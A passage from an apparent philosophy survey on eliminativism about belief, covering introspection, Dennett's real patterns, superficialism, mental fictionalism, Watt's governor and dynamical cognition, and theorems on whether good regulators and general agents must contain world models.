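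This answer works for someone who denies beliefs but accepts simpler representations, because she only has to show that the successor is not much like a belief. It is less convincing from someone who denies all content, because she needs a successor that differs from content on the central point. Oxygen differs from phlogiston in this way, since phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning object and oxygen combines with it. But the capacity to be wrong is central to content, and if the successor lacked it, the eliminativist could not say that folk psychology is wrong.

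### Looking inward

Lycan offers a more direct argument against eliminativism. In a 2019 passage that Parent quotes, he wrote, "We know there are propositional attitudes because we introspect them in ourselves". Like the charge of self-refutation, this is an armchair argument, but it relies on introspection. Parent, who is agnostic about eliminativism, thinks the argument fails.

Parent begins with Descartes. If I doubt that I am doubting, then I am doubting, so it seems I can be certain that I doubt. He replies that the argument shows only that nobody can rationally doubt that he doubts, which would be true even if nobody ever doubted anything. An eliminativist thinks people are never in states of doubt or certainty, so she can accept this result without granting that anyone is certain.

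Descartes also noticed that even if he was not really sitting by the fire, it still *appeared* to him that he was. It is hard to see how anyone could be wrong about such an appearance, because a merely apparent appearance would still be an appearance. Broad argued similarly in 1925 that a misjudgment about the mind is itself a mental event. Rosenberg accepts that people have conscious experiences, and says that these produce an illusion that thoughts have content. He adds that "illusion" here means only behavior that does not fit the environment, so that the illusion needs no content of its own.

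Parent tries to explain how such an illusion could arise. Suppose that seeing a fire puts someone's brain in a state that disposes her to affirm "I am sitting by the fire". As she learns English, her brain also comes to follow a rule:

Given a state that disposes me to affirm "p", enter a state that disposes me to affirm "It appears to me that p".

To follow the rule, her brain has to detect its own states, but it can do this without representing them as anything, just as a metal detector detects metal. Then, whenever she is disposed to say that she is sitting by the fire, she will say that it appears to her that she is, whether or not there are any appearances. Parent explains her certainty by a further rule. When her brain detects a disposition to affirm "It appears that p", it produces the same disposition again, rather than one to affirm "It appears that it appears that p". People therefore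 do not distinguish appearances from apparent appearances, and being disposed to report an appearance seems to guarantee that the report is true.

A critic might say that if English speakers use "It appears that p" in this way, the sentence is true whenever the rule applies. Parent compares an imaginary community of ancient Greeks who all agree that "Zeus is near" is true if thunder is audible. Their agreement does not bring Zeus any nearer. (Parent has also defended a fictionalist answer, on which self-ascriptions are true only as it is true that Sherlock Holmes lives in London.)

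The comparison with Zeus fits the story of Jones, whose friends learned to report their thoughts only after he taught them a theory of thoughts. If people learn to introspect in a similar way, their reports may be quick, confident and sincere, and still repeat the theory's mistakes. A Greek who grew up in Parent's community might find it just as obvious that he was hearing Zeus.

But we reject Zeus because we can explain thunder without anything much like a god, not because the Greeks learned to talk about him. Parent's rule, by contrast, requires a real inner state that fire causes, that the brain can detect, and that leads the person to say she is sitting by the fire. A reductionist could accept every detail of his account and still conclude that introspection detects beliefs. Parent thinks such a state differs from an appearance because it has no built-in standard of correctness, but we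 can't find out by introspection whether it has one.

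## Whether belief talk can be useful without being literally true

Eliminativists still say that people believe and want things, because they have no other practical way to predict what people will do. This way of talking may work for reasons that have little to do with inner states. Interpretivists and dispositionalists think such talk is often true anyway, because it describes patterns in how people act and react. Mental fictionalists think it is worth keeping even though it is not literally true.

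### Predicting a computer's next move

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. She could use the laws of physics to trace the currents through its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. This would work in principle but take far too long. She could instead take the design stance and follow the program's instructions step by step, assuming that nothing in the machine breaks. But even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict this way. Her best hope is the intentional stance, in which she assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asks what a rational player would do. If her pawn is attacking the computer's queen, the computer will probably move the queen.

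People take the same stance toward animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice. The stance fails when the thing is not rational enough; for example, a badly designed chess program may leave its queen where it is.

Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behavior people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not say that the computer really has beliefs, and the predictions are the same if we call what we ascribe "Intentional whatnots". This leaves open what sort of fact an ascription reports. *True Believers* contrasts two answers: having a belief might be like having a virus, an objective matter of what is inside a person, about which observers can make good guesses, or it might be like having style or talent.

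### Black bars and noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looks for a position between these two by asking when a pattern is really there. He had a computer print ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so that the rows formed five black bars. He then made six versions of this pattern, using different amounts of random noise to change some of the dots.

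Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only 1 percent of the dots deviate from the pattern of bars, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Specifying a number between 1 and 900 takes 10 bits, so a list of about nine exceptions takes about 90. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

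At 10 percent noise, a simple list of the 90 or so exceptions would take 900 bits and save nothing. A cleverer code does better. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, information theory gives the lowest possible average cost of recording the exceptions:

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

| Noise | Bits needed to record the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
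| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars takes a few more bits in each case. At 50 percent noise, a description that mentions the bars is slightly longer than the dot-by-dot list. By Dennett's test, the bars are no longer there, even though the same program printed this frame.

We often do not need an exact copy. Someone who bets on the color of the next dot can rely on the bars and accept that she will lose a quarter of her bets. Someone else may find some order in what she treats as noise and lose fewer bets, but this takes much more calculation. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

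To get from dots to beliefs, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbors on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off or stays off. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. In principle, one could build a computer from gliders and other patterns, using about 10¹³ cells, and program it to play chess. An observer who knew it was playing chess could predict what the cells would do by looking for white's best move. Otherwise she would have to apply the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. We save as much effort when we predict that a man will duck because he sees a brick coming, instead of tracing the light to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

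### What Dennett is a realist about

Dennett calls his view a mild realism, but he declines to say whether it is really a kind of realism or of instrumentalism, the view that belief talk is only a tool for prediction. Fodor would accept the pattern that belief talk describes as real only if it also showed up in the structures of the brain. Rorty thinks the pattern lies in how observers see things. Dennett replies to Rorty that anyone can win money by betting that people will duck when something is thrown at them, whereas nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology.

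This also helps to distinguish beliefs from demons. A doctor who thought a patient was possessed could predict that she would have more fits, but he could predict this equally well from her past fits. Ascribing wishes to the demon would not help him, while ascribing them to the patient would help him predict a great deal, such as whether she will come to her next appointment.

Dennett also thinks that beliefs have effects. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York learn from it that lunch is free. Changing the typeface affects the size of the crowd much less than changing what people take the sign to mean. In his view, anyone who has found a pattern like this has found a cause.

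But Dennett's realism does not extend to every particular belief. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella differently, and both usually predict her well. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. She kills herself, but Jones can treat this as noise, just as Brown did when Ella ordered the wrong dish. If Jones is right equally often in other cases where they disagree, and neither can learn from the other's successes, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

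He grants that evidence from the moments before her death would favor Brown, and that earlier details might have too. But he says that anyone who looked at such details would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This seems arbitrary, because if a brain scan a week earlier could have shown what Ella was going to decide, her family would certainly have counted it as evidence about her state of mind.

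### Believing that plaid dungarees are hideous

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that whether someone believes something depends entirely on readily observed facts. Dennett's view is one version of this superficialism. Schwitzgebel's own version is a form of dispositionalism, on which having a belief consists in tending to act and react in certain ways. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so if asked, to feel revolted when she sees them, and to think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. She may still keep quiet if the friend is sensitive, or wear them herself to put off an unwanted suitor. If she has enough of these tendencies across a wide range of situations, she has the belief, whatever else is true of her brain.

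Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but being an extravert just means being outgoing in the usual ways. An alien with a completely different brain would be just as extraverted if it were just as outgoing. On his view, having a belief similarly depends on patterns of behavior, feeling and silent thought, whatever mechanism produces them.

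Schwitzgebel also asks why we need the word "believe". Suppose Trina believes that dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons about them in the same way, but has an unusual inner architecture, so we decide to say that Jordan only "schmelieves" that they are hideous. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. We would use it for new acquaintances, whose architecture we don't know, and for most other purposes. He thinks this word would mean what "believe" means now, or should have meant.

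### An enormous lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up everything said so far in a table and printing the reply it finds there. Its makers chose each reply by working out what a sensible person would say. A table covering every 22-word string from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁸⁸ entries, ten times Churchland's figure for the number of elementary particles in the universe.

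A description of the machine's replies in terms of beliefs would be far shorter than the table, so by Dennett's test the machine has beliefs. Similarly, Schwitzgebel argues that on purely behavioral and interpretivist views, a block of balsa wood would believe plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like someone who did. His own view also requires conscious experience, so if the machine has none, it is at best an in-between case, with only some of what makes someone a believer.

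Most people would say that the lookup table believes nothing, and their reason may not be that it lacks consciousness. A person seems to draw on the same stored information about rain to make many different remarks, whereas the table has a separate entry for each remark, so a misprint in one would leave the others unchanged. If this difference is why we are unwilling to say that the table has beliefs, then inner structure matters to belief after all.

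Superficialists can reply that nobody could build the table. Any machine that fits in the universe has to work out its replies from something more compact, so sensible behavior over a wide range of situations is good evidence of a suitable inner structure, and we are justified in ascribing beliefs to people on the basis of what they do. But superficialists make the stronger claim that belief consists in surface facts, and even physically impossible cases count against such a claim. Schwitzgebel accepts this standard, since he admits that the balsa-wood believer is physically impossible too.

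### A manager who affirms equality

Superficialism works better for people whose words and actions conflict. For example, a manager might sincerely say that women are as capable as men, and be willing to argue for it, yet give the hardest projects to men and be surprised when a woman solves a difficult problem.

Dennett's distinction between opinions and beliefs suggests that the manager has the opinion that women are equally capable but does not believe it. An interpreter would use the opinion to predict his speeches and the lack of belief to predict his decisions. For Schwitzgebel, what the manager says and feels counts toward belief as well as what he does. The manager has some of the relevant tendencies and lacks others, so it is not quite right to say either that he believes women are equally capable or that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel's verdict is better because it takes all of this evidence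 into account.

A realist who thinks of beliefs as stored inner states may want to know whether the manager has stored the belief but acts from habit when he is in a hurry, or has never accepted it at all. The difference could matter a good deal to the women who work for him, since giving him more time might fix the problem only in the first case. But a superficialist can also account for this difference, because how the manager would react to having more time is another of his tendencies. Once we know all his tendencies, it is hard to see what we would learn by being told whether he *really* believes it.

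### Existing without being real

Posłajko (2024), in *Unreal Beliefs*, also thinks that we ascribe beliefs from surface facts and that our ascriptions are often true. But he concludes that though beliefs exist, they are not real, because he thinks a category is real only if it is a natural kind.

Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, explains this with predators and valves. We classify both by what they do, but predators seem to share many further properties, while a valve in a heart and a valve in a trumpet have almost nothing else in common. Heads of state are like valves. Some are near-dictators and others have only ceremonial duties, and nobody expects to discover surprising laws about them, though heads of state certainly exist. Posłajko thinks beliefs are similar. Of two people who believe that the sea is cold, one may refuse to swim, while the other, who likes cold water, goes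 in. They may have little in common apart from what they would say about the sea. He admits that psychologists could find interesting generalizations about people who share a belief, but he sees no good evidence of any so far.

Posłajko also thinks that when ordinary people notice how someone talks and acts, they correctly say that she believes the sea is cold, but then wrongly infer that a state stored inside her is causing the behavior. He wants us to keep ascribing beliefs without making this inference. We would then use beliefs to say what reasons justify an action, but no longer to say what caused it.

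Schwitzgebel replies that there may be no mistake to correct. The everyday concept of belief has conflicting elements. People do sometimes treat beliefs as stored causes, but they would also ascribe beliefs to an alien whose insides were nothing like ours. Dispositionalism is one legitimate way of making such a concept precise. When we say that someone acted *because* of what she believed, we need not mean that a hidden state caused her action, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Schwitzgebel also does not think a category has to interest scientists to be real. Posłajko answers that the simplest assumption is that "because" has its usual causal sense when we talk about beliefs, but he calls his account of what ordinary people think perhaps the riskiest part of his book.

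The word "real" makes little difference to the disagreement between Curry and Posłajko. Both accept that the woman at the window believes it will rain, and neither requires anything in particular to be stored in her head. They disagree about whether ordinary speakers are committed to inner causes, which surveys could partly settle. Curry argues in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that our grounds for saying that socially constructed beliefs exist are also grounds for calling them real by Posłajko's own definition. Whether they meet that definition depends on whether having a belief makes a person more predictable in ways that aren't built into the definition of belief. Psychologists could investigate this whether or not they called beliefs real.

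Posłajko's proposal to stop using beliefs in causal explanations would make a practical difference. A court that asks whether an employer fired a worker because she complained about safety wants to know what motivated the employer, not whether her lateness would have justified the firing. Under the revised practice, the court could not ask this in terms of what the employer believed and wanted. Dennett's example of the lunch sign suggests that we can keep asking such questions without supposing that beliefs are separate objects in the head.

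### Make-believe about the mind

Mental fictionalists go further than Posłajko and deny that belief ascriptions are literally true. Toon (2016), in *Fictionalism and the folk*, calls talk of mental states "a useful pretence for describing people and their behaviour". He draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton's example of telling someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The speaker pretends that Italy is a boot in order to say where the town is.

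Toon (2021) argues in *Minds, Materials, and Metaphors* that we treat people as if they had inner representations but do not take this too seriously. We might pretend, for instance, that the woman at the window carries a note in her head that reads "It will rain". She has no such note, but someone who carried and consulted one would take an umbrella, so the pretense helps us predict what she will do. In *Mind As Metaphor* (2023), Toon argues that we pick out complicated patterns in people's behavior and project them inward. He thinks public language is about things, but nothing in the mind is about anything.

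Toon is describing what he thinks people already do. Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology*, recommends a new way of understanding belief talk, whatever people mean by it now. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is false if it implies that there is a Santa Claus, but it is true if we understand it as "According to folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit". Parent suggests that eliminativists treat mental sentences in the same way:

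"p" is true if and only if F ⊢ "p"

Here F is the folk-psychological story written out as a list of sentences, and "⊢" means that a sentence can be formally derived from the list, as a computer program might do. F does not mention the woman at the window, but it can contain generalizations, such as that people who see dark clouds normally believe it will rain. If we add that she has seen dark clouds, we can derive that she believes it will rain.

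The rule applies only where we need mental vocabulary in practice. In a philosophical discussion about what exists, the eliminativist uses the words in their ordinary sense and says there are no beliefs. Without this restriction, she would have to agree that beliefs exist, since "Beliefs exist" follows from F.

### Parent's answer to Boghossian

Parent uses the rule to answer a further complaint of Boghossian's. If calling a sentence true only asserts it again, the eliminativist seems unable to say that neuroscience describes the facts any more than psychology does. Parent compares two sentences, the second of which is about GABA, a chemical that carries signals between neurons:

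- "Some actions are caused by beliefs and desires" is true if and only if F ⊢ "Some actions are caused by beliefs and desires".
- "GABA is present at the synapse" is true if and only if GABA is present at the synapse.

Both sentences are true in the deflationary sense. But asserting the first, where the rule applies, commits the eliminativist only to a claim about what can be derived from a list, while asserting the second commits her to the existence of a chemical. She can therefore say that neuroscience is true and *not merely* derivable from a fiction. She still can't say that it is robustly true, and Parent accepts that she can't be a realist in that sense about anything.

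The rule lets the eliminativist state the contrast she wants without contradicting herself, but it gives her no reason to draw the line where she does. A sceptic about neuroscience could list neuroscientific sentences and apply the same rule to them. Parent also admits that truths about what is funny will have the same status as truths about GABA unless we are fictionalists about humor too.

The eliminativist can also put any sentences she likes in F. If F included the sentence "People who see dark clouds normally believe it is Tuesday", the rule would make it true that the woman believes it is Tuesday. That would be a bad choice of F because it would not help us predict what the woman does. A good F captures the patterns that Dennett describes, but an interpretivist will then ask why those patterns are not enough to make the ascription literally true. The fictionalist has to reply that the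 word "belief" also implies an inner state with content, and Schwitzgebel doubts that it does.

### Whether speakers are pretending

People do not seem to be pretending when they talk about beliefs. A child who pours imaginary tea will admit, if an adult asks, that the cup is empty, but a woman who says that her husband believes the shop is open will not admit that he has no beliefs. A witness who swears that the accused believed the gun was loaded must not be pretending.

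This objection is a serious problem for Toon, but not for Parent, who is proposing a new way to use the words. Toon can reply that people often use metaphors without noticing, and that they don't take this one very seriously, since they never ask how many inches long a belief is or exactly how many beliefs someone has. But people don't ask how long someone's extraversion is either, and we do not conclude that extraversion is make-believe. A dispositionalist can explain equally well why we don't ask these questions, without saying that the witness is speaking figuratively.

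The other main objection is that pretending seems to be a mental state with content. To pretend that a tree stump is a bear, a child apparently has to imagine a bear. In *Unreal Beliefs: Editorial Introduction*, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report Posłajko's version of this objection, which is that we can distinguish talk about a fiction from talk about the actual world only by taking different attitudes toward them. If so, the fictionalist needs the states she denies. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon says that critics often call this problem "cognitive collapse" and argues that fictionalism can avoid it.

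Toon responds by treating pretense as a social practice. The children in the game follow a public rule that stumps count as bears. They shout "Bear!" when they come to a stump, run away from it, and correct anyone who walks up to it. Their shout is about bears because of how their community uses the word. We can describe all of this without mentioning anything in their heads. *Folk psychology as collective imagination*, a commentary on Toon's book, similarly suggests that a shared practice of imagining can become part of people's habits and even their surroundings.

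This reply is consistent, because Toon denies content only to inner states. It would not help someone who also denied that words have content. But Toon still has to distinguish a child who is playing from one who is really frightened, since both run and shout. Unlike the frightened child, the child who is playing will sit on the stump when the game is over, and will laugh if someone offers to fetch a ranger. A dispositionalist would say that these tendencies make up the belief that it is only a stump. Toon can describe the tendencies without using the word "belief", but he can't explain what pretending is without mentioning them.

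The social account also makes the first objection harder to answer. If pretending requires only a habitual shared practice, and no special state of mind, then people can pretend without knowing it. But the children can stop playing and say what is really there. Adults who talk about beliefs never stop in this way, so it is hard to see how their make-believe differs from simply meaning what they say.

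## Whether cognition can be explained without inner representations

If nothing in the head is about anything, as Toon holds, scientists need another way to explain intelligent behavior. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested a steam engine as a model.

### Watt's governor

Factory owners needed the flywheel of a steam engine to turn at a constant speed, though the steam pressure and the load kept changing. James Watt solved the problem by borrowing a device from windmills. He connected the flywheel to a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outward, which raises the arms. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

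Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, t is time, ω is the engine's speed, n is a gearing constant (so nω is the spindle's speed), g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r measures friction at the hinges. The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term raises the arms, the second pulls them down, and the third slows their movement. If the arms are half a meter long, they settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times.

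An engineer could instead build a device that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. That device would need symbols for the speeds. Watt's governor does not follow these steps, and van Gelder denies that its arm angle represents the speed. He says that nobody mentions representations when explaining how it works. The angle also lags behind the speed whenever the speed is changing, so the two do not correlate well. Most importantly, the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and he thinks this relationship is too subtle for the notion of representation to capture.

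Van Gelder used a governor as an example of a dynamical system, one whose state changes over time in a way that equations can describe. He did not think that a governor has a mind. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder 1998) defends the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis.

The philosopher William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that van Gelder has described a representation without calling it one. A valve cannot respond directly to the speed of a flywheel, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use. The angle therefore carries information about the speed that the valve uses, and Bechtel thinks this makes the angle a stand-in for the speed. When the angle lags behind a change in speed, it briefly misrepresents the speed.

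Bechtel is right that feedback does not prevent something from being a representation. A speedometer still represents a car's speed when the driver reads it and brakes, changing the speed it shows. It is less clear that the angle is a representation just because something uses it.

### Robots and fly balls

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought engineers should stop trying to give robots an inner model of their surroundings, because the world is its own best model. His group at MIT built Herbert, a robot that collected soda cans from people's offices using many simple controllers that did not send each other messages. One steered it toward things that looked like cans, and another extended the arm when the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so the can itself triggered the grasp without a signal from the controller that moved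 the arm.

People may catch fly balls in a similar way. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out a method that is easier than estimating the ball's speed and direction and calculating where it will land. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of α is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. Suppose the ball leaves the bat at 20 meters per second upward and 15 meters per second forward. Without air resistance, and with gravity rounded to 10 meters per second squared, it lands after four seconds, 60 meters away. For a fielder who stands still, tan α changes as follows.

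| Distance of fielder from batter | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 meters (the ball goes over his head) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 meters (the ball comes to him) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 meters (the ball lands in front of him) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Let α be the angle at which a fielder looks up at the ball, so that tan α is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. If he is standing where the ball will come down, tan α rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, he should run back, and if its rise slows, he should run forward. A fielder who keeps it rising steadily will meet the ball. When the ball comes down to eye level, its height is zero but tan α is well above zero, which is possible only if the distance has also shrunk to zero. The method works even if air resistance or wind changes the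 ball's path.

In the 1990s the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders and found that they ran roughly this way. The fielders usually reached the landing place at the same time as the ball, instead of running straight there and waiting.

Anthony Chemero's *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) treats cases like this as models for psychology in general. The fielder's running and what he sees affect each other, so Chemero would describe the fielder and the ball as a single system. He accepts that even the governor can be described as using representations, but he thinks this adds nothing once we have the equations. Hutto and Myin, who are enactivists, think of perceiving as something an animal does rather than as building an inner picture. They would say that the fielder's running is directed at the ball, but that nothing in his visual system is true or false of it.

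This explanation doesn't require an inner representation of the ball's path or landing place. But some inner state of the fielder still has to register whether tan α is accelerating, and he will miss the catch if it is wrong. Whether that state is a representation is the same question as whether the governor's arm angle is one.

### Absent and abstract things

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that opponents of representation had concentrated on convenient problems like that of the fielder, who can see the ball the whole time. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these concern things that are absent or do not exist. If the woman with the umbrella packs it for a trip to Norway next month, she cannot be responding to the clouds there. Others concern things that share only an abstract property. A shopper can notice that a hat, a sandwich and a train ticket are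 all overpriced, although they do not look, sound or smell alike.

One reply is that people seldom plan with their brains alone. They use calendars, lists and maps, and they talk to each other. Hutto and Myin, who accept content in creatures with a language, can say that the woman plans her trip with the help of public words. This reply doesn't explain how animals without language plan, such as the rats whose place cells reveal which path they will take.

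Another reply is to try to explain a representation-hungry task without representations. Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager (2002) handed people rods of different lengths and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one, without letting them try. The rods grew steadily longer or shorter from trial to trial, and people's answers depended partly on their previous answers. A dynamical model with two stable states, one for "yes" and one for "no", fit this pattern. But the rod and the object were both in front of them, and only the reaching was imaginary. The model also describes when people switch answers more than how they judge a rod's length.

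Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin (2014) think the distinction is irrelevant. Past experience can change a person so that she acts appropriately toward something absent. In their view, we have no more reason to call this change a representation than in simpler cases, so the argument has to begin with those.

They are right that absence alone proves little, since a burned hand doesn't represent the fire, even though it stays red long after the fire has gone out. But the woman can also work out what she would do if her flight were late, if the hotel lent out umbrellas, or if she went to Spain instead. Although her past has changed her, to explain this ability we also need to know what in her enables her to compare trips she has never taken.

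### Doing work by representing

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey asks what a state has to do to count as a representation. He calls this the job description challenge. Anyone who posits a representation must show that it does its job by standing for something, not just by being caused by one thing and causing another. Pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. The pin is only a causal relay, and Ramsey thinks the same has been shown of many supposed representations in neuroscience, such as cells that respond to edges.

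By this standard the governor's arm angle seems to be a relay too. Bechtel's reasons for calling it a representation apply equally well to the firing pin. The trigger cannot set off the cartridge directly, so the gunsmith added a pin to pass on the trigger's movement in a form that affects the cartridge. Bechtel could answer that the angle, unlike the pin, has many values, and that their order mirrors the order of the engine's speeds. This is true, and the valve depends on it. (The philosopher Alex Morgan has argued that for this reason even simple detectors meet the requirements of a structural theory.)

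A street map meets Ramsey's demand. Someone a hundred miles from a town can use its map to work out that closing a bridge would double the walk to the station. She gets the right answer because the lines on the map are arranged like the streets, and nothing happening in the town at that moment affects the map. The governor cannot work like this because its arms follow the engine's current speed, and it cannot be used to test a speed at which the engine isn't running.

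This difference does not depend on whether a system works by symbols or by continuous change. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that enactivists have relied too much on intuitions about the governor, and suggests the MONIAC as a better comparison. The MONIAC is a 1940s machine in which colored water flows between tanks the way money flows through an economy. It is as much a dynamical system as the governor, but an economist can open a valve to see what a tax cut might do.

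A hidden unit in a neural network may help represent something or may only relay activity. Suppose a unit becomes active whenever the input is about dogs, and this makes the network more likely to answer "has fur". If that is all we know, the unit could be just a relay. Now suppose a network controls a robot in a maze. The patterns of activity in its hidden units are related to each other as places in the maze are, and the network runs through several sequences of these patterns before choosing a route. Those patterns work like a map, and each unit is part of the map. We cannot tell the two cases apart by finding out what activates a single unit.

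### The good regulator theorem

Some theorists think they can prove that any successful agent must have a model of its surroundings. The best-known attempt is by Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their setup, an event *s* in a system and a regulator's response *r* together determine an outcome *z*. The regulator consists of the probabilities p(r | s) of its responses to each event. It is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

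H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way, so a mapping from events to responses describes everything it does.

To prove this, suppose a heating controller usually turns on the boiler on cold days but occasionally leaves it off, so the room is sometimes warm and sometimes cold. This controller is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only when the responses lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those responses makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcome.

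Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping". But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping may assign the same response to every event. By that definition, a boiler that is always on would be a model of the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, because a room that is always freezing has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that their title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

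Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that does cover every good regulator, but with a weaker notion of having a model. An observer matches each inner state of the agent with a set of conditions its surroundings might be in, and treats this set as what the agent believes. When the governor's arms are at 60 degrees, for example, the observer might say the governor believes the engine's speed is within a certain range. The sets must change with each new input as a careful reasoner's beliefs would, except that the agent may forget things. An observer can always find such a matching if the agent can keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits.

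The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one inner state, so under the theorem it has a single, unchanging belief that things are in some condition in which the door will stay open. Virgo and colleagues don't think we need to take this belief seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri (2020) similarly describes Watt's governor as a device that reduces errors in its predictions about the engine, but concludes that the model behind these predictions may exist only in an observer's description.

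### General agents and world models

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is more demanding. It concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of steps that the agent must complete in order. A household robot, for instance, might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger. Richens and colleagues make four main assumptions.

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
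- The probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes.
- The agent can always see which state the world is in, and it does not choose at random.
- For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, someone who knows only which actions the agent would choose for which goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error no greater than this:

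|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *P* is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. For goals of 10,001 steps it is within about 0.007.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an elevator button works 70 percent of the time. We ask a robot to press it ten times and give it a choice of goals. It can aim for the button to work at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better goal, with a 65 percent chance of success. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 percent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches goals when *r* reaches 7, which lets us infer that the button works close to 70 percent of the time. More presses give a more precise estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late,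 which makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average if the agents did well on most long goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude, in answer to Brooks, that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. But their theorem does not apply to the favorite examples of opponents of representation, such as a governor or a fielder chasing a ball, because each has only one goal. They also prove that if an agent's goals all concern the next moment, nobody can recover anything from it about the probabilities of different outcomes, even if it achieves those goals as well as possible. An agent that wants the elevator to come now only needs to know which action is most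 likely to bring it. The theorem applies to agents that can handle long sequences of steps, the sort of ability that Clark and Toribio had in mind.

Several papers in 2026 changed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet the last assumption. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses by looking only at its goal and the present state will fall below any fixed fraction of the best possible performance on some long goal. They therefore test an agent on one kind of transition at a time, and recover only the parts of the world that it handles well. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that agents with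 certain general abilities must encode a partial model of the world, based on what they can do in it. It relies on Gibson's notion of affordances, which Chemero uses to avoid inner models.

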